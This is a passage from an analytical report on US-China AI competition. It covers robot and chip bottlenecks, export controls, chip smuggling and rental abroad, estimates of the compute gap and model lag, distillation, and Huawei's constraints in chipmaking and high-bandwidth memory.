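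Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is Amdahl's law again, with a physical share of 5% instead of 30%. The argument holds only if displaced workers can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful for a task such as repairing chipmaking equipment.

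Binder also argues that minerals would not stop the expansion, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and even a large rise in its cost would matter little. That argument works for gradual depletion but not for an embargo. Magnets are a tiny part of a robot's cost, but a manufacturer that can't get them may have to redesign its motors or stop production. Even with 402 industries, the tables also combine many products in each category, so they would not show a shortage of one narrow item, such as precision reducers.

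Slow adoption and regulation could also cause delays. Binder considers a few years' delay in adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. But a few years could be decisive for the balance between countries. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the production of its rival. If output doubles every two years, the same head start gives it twice the production. A country that invents the AI first but takes three years longer to build the factories could therefore end up far behind.

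### When factories would limit AI before chips do

Chips are still the tighter limit in late 2026. Annual sales of AI chips, measured in compute, have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the IFR expects robot installations to rise only from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. If compute sales kept growing at that rate and the IFR forecast held, annual compute sales would grow almost 16-fold by 2029 and robot installations by less than a quarter. This gap does not yet make robots the limit, because more compute would not let today's robots do much more useful work.

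That would change if robots became reliable enough for ordinary manual work. The limit would then depend on how much compute each robot needed. If each needed a tenth of an H100 equivalent on average, ten million robots would need one million H100 equivalents, or about 5% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates existed at the end of 2025. Factories and gears would limit physical work long before chips did. If each robot needed two H100 equivalents, ten million robots would use the entire stock, and chips would remain the limit.

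The physical limit would probably be tightest soon after such a breakthrough, because developers could distribute the new software at once but manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories. Robot makers would have long waiting lists, and prices for reducers and motors would rise even if renting chips became cheaper. China would have an advantage during this period because it can build factories sooner and already has more of the suppliers. Its shortage of advanced chips would matter less if small onboard models could control the robots, and much more if each robot depended on a large model in a data centre.

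## How large the US-China compute gap is, and why the models are closer

American export controls are the main reason China is short of advanced chips. Chinese companies have still obtained many American chips, some legally and some not, though nobody knows exactly how many. Most recent estimates put American compute at between six and eleven times China's, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than a year.

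### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The first rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the H800, which matched the H100's speed on AI arithmetic but had slower links to other chips.

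A second rule took effect on 17 November 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that it changed the technical thresholds, which brought the H800 under the export controls. The rule also required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024. The plan had leaked in July, and according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Chinese firms used the months before the restrictions to stockpile enough memory for the next few years.

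In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether some older restrictions still applied. BIS settled one such question on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else owned in another country, a practice BIS acted against in November 2026.

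### Licensed sales

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to export chips as good as Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, and President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, an independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, the buyer has to screen remote users, and the applicant has to list any users from China, Russia and several other countries.

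The H200 is useful but no longer current, and it takes about five to match two of Nvidia's GB200s. Sales started slowly because the rules were uncertain. The Chinese government also limits demand because it wants domestic chipmakers to grow. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, the government has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

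### Smuggling

Investigators who look for individual smuggled chips find few. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. Kondi also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These figures cover only chips named in the documents, and Kondi says they almost certainly understate the total.

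*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, uses national trade totals instead. Taiwan's export statistics record the country a server is shipped to, while China's import statistics record the country where it was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia and China lists it as an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

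That mismatch does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. To distinguish these from AI servers, Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the goods by the number of units. For trade through Indonesia and Malaysia, the average is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs but about right for a server full of AI chips. The average jumped in 2026, when they estimate the goods were worth at least about $11 billion.

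SemiAnalysis, which also has private sources, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China in total. By Epoch AI's power figures, that would be about 1 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The $11 billion in the public trade data accounts for only part of this. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, that sum would buy about 220,000 chips, which draw roughly 0.45 GW. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes missing from the data. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest of these routes is re-export from the United States.

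The price evidence is strong because it is hard to think of another kind of server that costs $400,000 and reaches China through Malaysia. Licensed H200s would create a similar mismatch between Taiwanese and Chinese figures, but they must go through the United States for testing, so they should not arrive from Southeast Asia. The 1.5 GW total is less certain because SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers, and outsiders cannot check the private part. Still, even the public $11 billion figure is about 800 times the value of the shipments Kondi traced.

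### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can train models on chips outside China by sending their code and data to a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand and downloading the finished model. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models this way. Until November 2026 this was legal as long as a company that complied with the export rules owned and ran the hardware. Training abroad also gave Chinese developers access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than anything they could buy under licence. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies could even build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

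Nobody knows how much American cloud compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, but the top of that range is implausible. American cloud companies have about 16 million H100e, and the five leading American AI developers were using about 6 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese companies rented 9 million, only about a million would be left for all other customers.

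In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models. A senior White House official accused the company of obtaining banned Nvidia chips and of using others remotely through Thailand. BIS then began to list the countries where Chinese firms rented chips. But in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, Stanciuc (2026) doubted that BIS had the power to regulate rentals, because Congress had given it authority over goods that cross borders.

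The rule of 19 November 2026 gets around this by regulating the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

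"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by how many bits each number has. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s. The illustrative 10²⁶ FLOP training run described earlier would take 14 years on 760 H100s. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough for small experiments or a modest service, but not for a frontier model. Renting just under the limit from each of many data centres would not help much, because the rule adds together sites linked to work as one, and unlinked sites would be of little use for a single large training run.

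The rule will take time to have its full effect. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the only stated penalty for not getting one is "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals could be contested. Suppliers have reacted faster than the law requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks have paused loans for related projects, and that data centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

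### Six to one or eleven to one

The most detailed estimate of the gap comes from a December 2026 study by Pilz and Khan for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It gives four ratios for the end of 2026, and the largest is almost twice the smallest.

| Source | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | Chips located in each country | About 11 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Chips that each country's companies use, wherever they are | 8.1 to 1 |
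| Pilz and Khan | Top five developers in each country | 10 to 1 (80% interval 6 to 18) |
| Pilz and Khan | The same developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |
| Parrack | National AI compute | 9 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | Chips in the US, against all compute available to Chinese firms, in 2027 | 6 or 7 to 1; 12 to 1 with strict enforcement |

The first two ratios differ mainly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts toward China's total when compute is assigned by user, but toward neither country's when it is assigned by location. Suppose China has one unit of compute at home, the United States has 11, and American companies also use 11. A ratio of 8.1 to 1 by user then means that Chinese companies use 1.36 units, about a quarter of them abroad. The true share may be higher, because American companies also run chips in other countries.

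The location ratio also suggests how much smuggling matters to China. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, from about 20 million H100e to 50 million, and the United States had 11 times as much as China, China could have at most about 4.2 million. The diverted chips, which SemiAnalysis puts at 1 to 1.8 million H100e, would then make up about a quarter or more of the compute in China, but a much smaller share of the world's.

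The gap is wider between the top five developers than between all users, which suggests that the leading American developers have a larger share of their country's compute than their Chinese counterparts do. The developers' gap is 10 to 1 in arithmetic, which is the better guide to how much they can train. It narrows to 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read from memory. Generating text depends heavily on that speed, so the second ratio better indicates how many users they can serve. The Chinese developers' chips have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic, partly because Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic to satisfy the 2023 rule but left its memory fast.

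Parrack's 9 to 1 ratio is close to Pilz and Khan's national figures. But the 3.5-fold advantage that Parrack assumes for a single leading American developer is below Pilz and Khan's range for the top five. The two figures could be compatible if the Chinese counterpart is the largest in the country, or if the American developers' extra chips mostly serve customers. If neither is true, Parrack understates how much faster American research can go.

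Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares chips located in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can get, including smuggled and rented chips. This makes the gap smaller than a comparison by location would, and it counts a chip that a Chinese company rents in Virginia on both sides. The difference between the paper's scenarios is more informative, with the 2027 gap rising from 6 or 7 times to 12 times if smuggling and rental rules are strictly enforced and H200 licences end. If the American stock is about the same in both cases, these three routes would otherwise supply between two-fifths and half of the compute Chinese firms could use in 2027.

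The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, publishes a count of compute that puts China ahead. A national total can put China ahead if it includes ordinary servers, or chips too scattered or poorly connected for large models, but such a total is a poor measure of the compute available for advanced AI. Chinese developers also behave as if they were short of compute. Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia chips. Chinese developers also train models in Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if they had surplus compute at home.

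Estimates by Western researchers also have weaknesses. Smuggled chips are hard to count, cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers, and Chinese chips differ from Nvidia's in ways that a single conversion rate doesn't capture. Pilz and Khan's interval of 6 to 18 times for the top developers reflects this uncertainty. A gap of around eight to ten times is a reasonable central estimate for late 2026.

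### Why a two-year gap in chips is not a two-year gap in models

The stock of AI compute has been growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year. At those rates, a tenfold lead equals 1.9 to 2.5 years of growth, so China has about as much compute now as the United States had around two years ago. If compute alone determined how good models are, Chinese models would also be about two years behind.

They are closer mainly because models also improve through better methods, which Chinese developers can learn. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better methods have made each unit of it go about three times as far each year. Together these raise effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, 12- to 15-fold a year. If a developer has the same methods as the leader but fewer chips, its expected lag is:

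lag in years = ln(ratio of training compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Leader's advantage in training compute | Equivalent growth in chip stock | Expected lag in models |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × | 1.0 to 1.4 years | About 6 months |
| 6.2 × | 1.5 to 2.0 years | 8 to 9 months |
| 10 × | 1.9 to 2.5 years | 10 to 11 months |

The calculation is crude, but its lags are close to those that analysts report. It also shows that Chinese models can be only several months behind despite a very large compute gap. The lag could be longer than in the table if American developers keep their best methods secret, and shorter if Chinese developers save compute in ways that American ones do not.

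Diminishing returns to compute also keep the difference in model quality modest. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold advantage in training compute produces roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Users would notice that, but the weaker model can still do much of the same work.

#### Published methods and efficient design

The formula assumes that methods spread instantly. They do spread quickly, and the AI Futures Project doubts that either country can keep a large lead in methods, though it thinks the United States is probably ahead. But American developers publish much less than they did in 2020, and a method kept secret for six months can add up to six months to the follower's lag.

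DeepSeek shows how much a company can do with borrowed and improved methods. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rule. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter for each token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much, although it would have been somewhat better. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote its software to work around the H800's slow links between chips.

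DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That figure left out its earlier research and experiments, which usually cost far more than the final run, so it didn't prove that frontier AI no longer needed much compute, as many people concluded. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could use them on many more chips. Savings available to both sides don't remove the American advantage, though the chip shortage gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to look for new ones.

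#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends a large number of questions to an American model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be very cheap. A million worked answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $150,000 at $15 per million tokens. The stronger model's owner may have used a lot of compute on reinforcement learning before the model could give those answers, and the developer copying it skips much of that.

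A developer can't distill a rival's model, which means training its own model on the rival's answers, until the rival releases it. Even if collecting the answers and training on them takes only three months, the developer's model will be at least three months behind the best public model, and further behind any better model that the rival uses only internally. Distillation can help a developer keep up, but it offers no obvious way to overtake the rival. It also works less well for long tasks, because the developer sees the answers but usually not the full reasoning behind them.

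Developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, limiting how many queries each customer can make and hiding the model's reasoning. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a crackdown in November 2026 by the US government and American AI companies on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to delay flagship models at Z.ai and DeepSeek. If so, distillation had been helping both companies. It is hard to say how much it helped, because the new chip rule took effect in the same month.

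#### Concentrating scarce chips

A developer with few chips can use a larger share of them to train its best model. In Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax put 22.6% of its research and development compute spending into final training runs, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. If a company had a tenth of OpenAI's research compute but put the same share into final runs as MiniMax, OpenAI's advantage in those runs would be only 4.2 to 1. By the formula above, the company would lag by six or seven months, instead of the 10 or 11 months implied by a 10-to-1 gap.

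This leaves the company with less compute to try new ideas and makes it depend more on other people's. A country can make a similar choice between research and customers. Parrack imagines that China puts half its compute into research and development and an American developer matches that amount. With a 9 to 1 advantage, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The two countries' models could then be almost equally good, even though the American models did far more work in total.

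Close benchmark scores may also exaggerate how close the models are. When the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores cannot differ much, and distillation works well for the short questions with clear answers that most tests use. Chinese models probably lag further behind on long, unsupervised tasks than on these tests.

### Is the lag getting longer?

By mid-2026 the trend seemed to favour China. In April, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that conclusion from Stanford University's annual AI Index, along with a sharp fall in the number of AI experts moving to the United States. Also in April, Chan put China's lag at several months or more, and in July Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on benchmarks.

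By November, estimates of the lag were slightly longer. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that the US led by six to nine months and had roughly seven times the compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months. These estimates are different people's judgements, not repeated measurements, so they do not establish that the lag has grown.

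Delayed releases are better evidence. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 26 November based on people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not arrive until the middle of 2027. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses foreign compute entirely.

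The longer a developer goes between releases, the further it falls behind before the next one. If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its best public model could be up to a year old instead of six months. American developers would keep releasing new models in the meantime, so Moonshot's gap just before each release would be up to six months longer, even if every new Kimi were as close to the frontier as K3 was.

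The rule's effect is uncertain because the sources are anonymous, companies often miss release dates for ordinary technical reasons, and a Chinese developer may find it convenient to blame American rules. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain the whole delay. Moonshot's forecast is for a complete loss of foreign compute, which it may avoid if some of its providers get licences or ignore the rule.

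The formula suggests a smaller effect for Chinese developers as a group. If strict enforcement halved their training compute, their expected lag would grow by about three months. A company that rents nearly all its chips abroad would lose far more than half of its compute, while one with a large stock of chips in China might lose very little. The effect would also be gradual, because the models Chinese developers release in early 2027 will mostly have been trained on compute they had before the rule.

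A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and methods still improved threefold a year, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of about 14 months instead of 10 or 11. China would look further behind even though the difference in quality between the models was the same. If progress sped up instead, the lag could shrink without Chinese models getting any closer in capability.

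## Whether China can make enough of its own AI chips

As the United States tightens its rules on selling and renting out chips, Chinese developers depend more on chips from Chinese factories. Huawei, which designs the Ascend series, is the largest domestic supplier. The compute it can produce in a year comes down to wafers, working chips per wafer, performance per chip and matching memory:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

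finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

compute = finished chips × performance per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, supplies most of the wafers. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is trying to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Printing circuits without the best machines

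A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer, and other machines then etch the pattern into the surface. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k, which depends on the process, is about 0.3 in practice. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which gives an aperture of 1.35 and lines of about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33, they can print lines of about 12 nanometres. (The "7 nm" in the name of a chip process is a label for a generation and does not give the width of any line.)

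Only ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore uses DUV machines with multipatterning, which splits each fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another in the gaps between earlier lines. Each pass adds coating, exposure, etching and cleaning steps, and must align with the previous one to within a few nanometres. If a chip needed 30 extra steps and each ruined 1% of the remaining dies, 26% would be lost. The extra steps also take time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, versus about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

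In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield at below 50% for 7 nm chips and TSMC's at 90%. Large dies suffer most because each is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's prospects gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die would have a 12% yield. The lower yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950 of 2026. At the example's defect rate, a wafer would provide about 14 working dies of 665 mm² or 50 of 400 mm². Both chips use two dies, so Huawei would get about 7 of the old chips per wafer or 25 of the new ones.

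Wafers are not Huawei's tightest limit. At 25 chips per wafer, 1.5 million chips a year would take 5,000 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone chips use much of that capacity, and so will Huawei's rival Cambricon need some of it, since it was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But Huawei is also building three plants of its own. Their combined capacity would exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, which summarises a Financial Times report.

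SMIC still has little experience making large AI dies in volume. TSMC made 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company in violation of export controls. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that every Ascend 910B and 910C that investigators had examined by then contained TSMC dies.

### Performance per chip

Huawei's Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. One reason is that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Another is that Huawei's dies are smaller.

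Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which increase the risk of faults. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Even if the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950, as planned, it will be less than a third as fast as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, until the Ascend 970 in late 2028.

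Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. It suits phone chips better than AI chips because both dies in a stack must work, and smaller dies have higher yields. If 70% of small dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies, compared with only about 1% at a yield of 12%. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and does not plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips in 2028, with much denser layers.

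Huawei's chips compare better on memory speed. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, reads 4 terabytes a second, half as much as the B300. Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000, half the price of a B300, so the two may offer the same memory speed per dollar. Software problems reduce some of that value. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers' growing use of Ascend chips should help Huawei find and fix such problems.

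### Memory is the tightest limit

Huawei relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million of the 13 million stacks in China's stockpile between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

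Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much still depends on foreign supplies.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

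Huawei's 950PR avoids the HBM shortage by using slower memory. Huawei designed it to process users' input, which needs less memory speed than writing the answer, so it could save its HBM for the 950DT. In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that, without smuggling, the supply of Chinese HBM would limit Huawei to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei has since used slower memory to make far more chips than they expected, though these are less useful for generating text.

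Even the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei ships its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites Korean reports that CXMT was still testing HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's compute output for the year will be about 14% lower than Epoch AI estimates.

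The consulting firm Futurum is more optimistic. Its *Escape Velocity* calls China's lag in HBM "one cycle, not one decade" and says CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, a more advanced type than HBM3, in 2026. The November evidence contradicts that. Chinese memory designs do seem to be improving, but the shortage is of finished stacks. According to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), Huawei will present a design with twice the density of data connections of the Korean chips now in mass production.

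CXMT has the means to expand. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, thanks to new capacity and high prices for ordinary memory. But those prices give CXMT a reason to keep making ordinary memory instead of switching lines to HBM. Epoch AI relies on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's model, the usable HBM available to Nvidia falls from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. By then, Huawei's weaker chips will hold it back almost as much as the shortage of memory.

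### Is Huawei's output 4% of Nvidia's?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) states that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027, citing an analysis of the two companies' product plans. The same percentages appear in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), by McGuire, a former US national security official. But there they describe a deliberately generous case in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's central estimate is half as many chips, which works out at under 3% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

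Anthropic has an interest in tighter export controls, which it openly calls for, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs chips that are in short supply. But here it chose the figures that make Huawei look stronger, and mistakenly presented a generous scenario as a forecast. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

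| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, central case | 1 million chips | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, generous case (cited by Anthropic) | 2 million chips | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100e) | Under 4%, and at most 6% | |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | About 0.5% | About 1% in 2028 |

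The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, or 1% to 2% of American production. Huawei's own plans were also lower than Epoch AI's count. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company aimed for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 chips at two dies each. The Wall Street Journal later reported a target of 1.5 million chips.

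Anthropic's 4% for 2026 is therefore defensible, but near the top of the range. Its 2% for 2027 is plausible only if Huawei keeps obtaining memory beyond the Chinese HBM supply. Both figures compare Huawei with Nvidia rather than China with the United States. Huawei makes roughly 80% of China's domestic AI compute, and Nvidia has large American competitors. Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came to about two million H100e, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year. The gap between the two countries' total stocks of compute is much smaller, because China also has imported, smuggled and rented chips.

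### Can more chips and cheap power make up the difference?

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs. Patel, Nishball and Xie calculate that the Huawei system delivers 300 petaFLOP (300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP) per second of 16-bit arithmetic, almost double the Nvidia rack, and has 3.6 times as much memory. This shows that Huawei can engineer a system that competes with Nvidia's.

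Huawei's CloudMatrix system draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's GB200 rack, and uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power needed to match Nvidia's computation costs about $220,000 a year, which is small compared with the price of the system's 384 AI chips. China also has plenty of electricity, so the inefficiency is not a major obstacle to running the system.

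Making the chips is harder. The AI Futures Project estimates that Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's equipment for the same performance, even though it uses TSMC dies and Samsung memory. It could need more with Chinese parts. When memory limits production, using twice as much per unit of compute halves the compute a country can build.

Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT will make two million stacks of HBM in 2026. A CloudMatrix system needs 3,072 stacks, eight for each of its 384 910C chips, so that supply would be enough for about 650 systems. Together they would provide around 200,000 H100e, less than 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, and draw 364 megawatts. China plans to add about 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, more than 800 times as much. Extra power can make up for inefficient chips, but it would not let China build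 more systems than this HBM supply allows.

Making many more chips would help if Huawei could do it, but McGuire calculates that even 100 times its 2025 production would give Huawei less than half of Nvidia's compute output in 2027. Larger systems also lose some of their extra speed to communication between chips. Huawei's next product, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, but distant chips share links that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks good software could keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, particularly for mixture-of-experts models. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

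### Do export controls slow China's chip industry or speed it up?

Critics of the controls, including Zhang in Global Times, argue that they give Chinese chipmakers customers and a reason to replace foreign suppliers. Independent evidence also supports this view. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huang later said its share had fallen to zero, and Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

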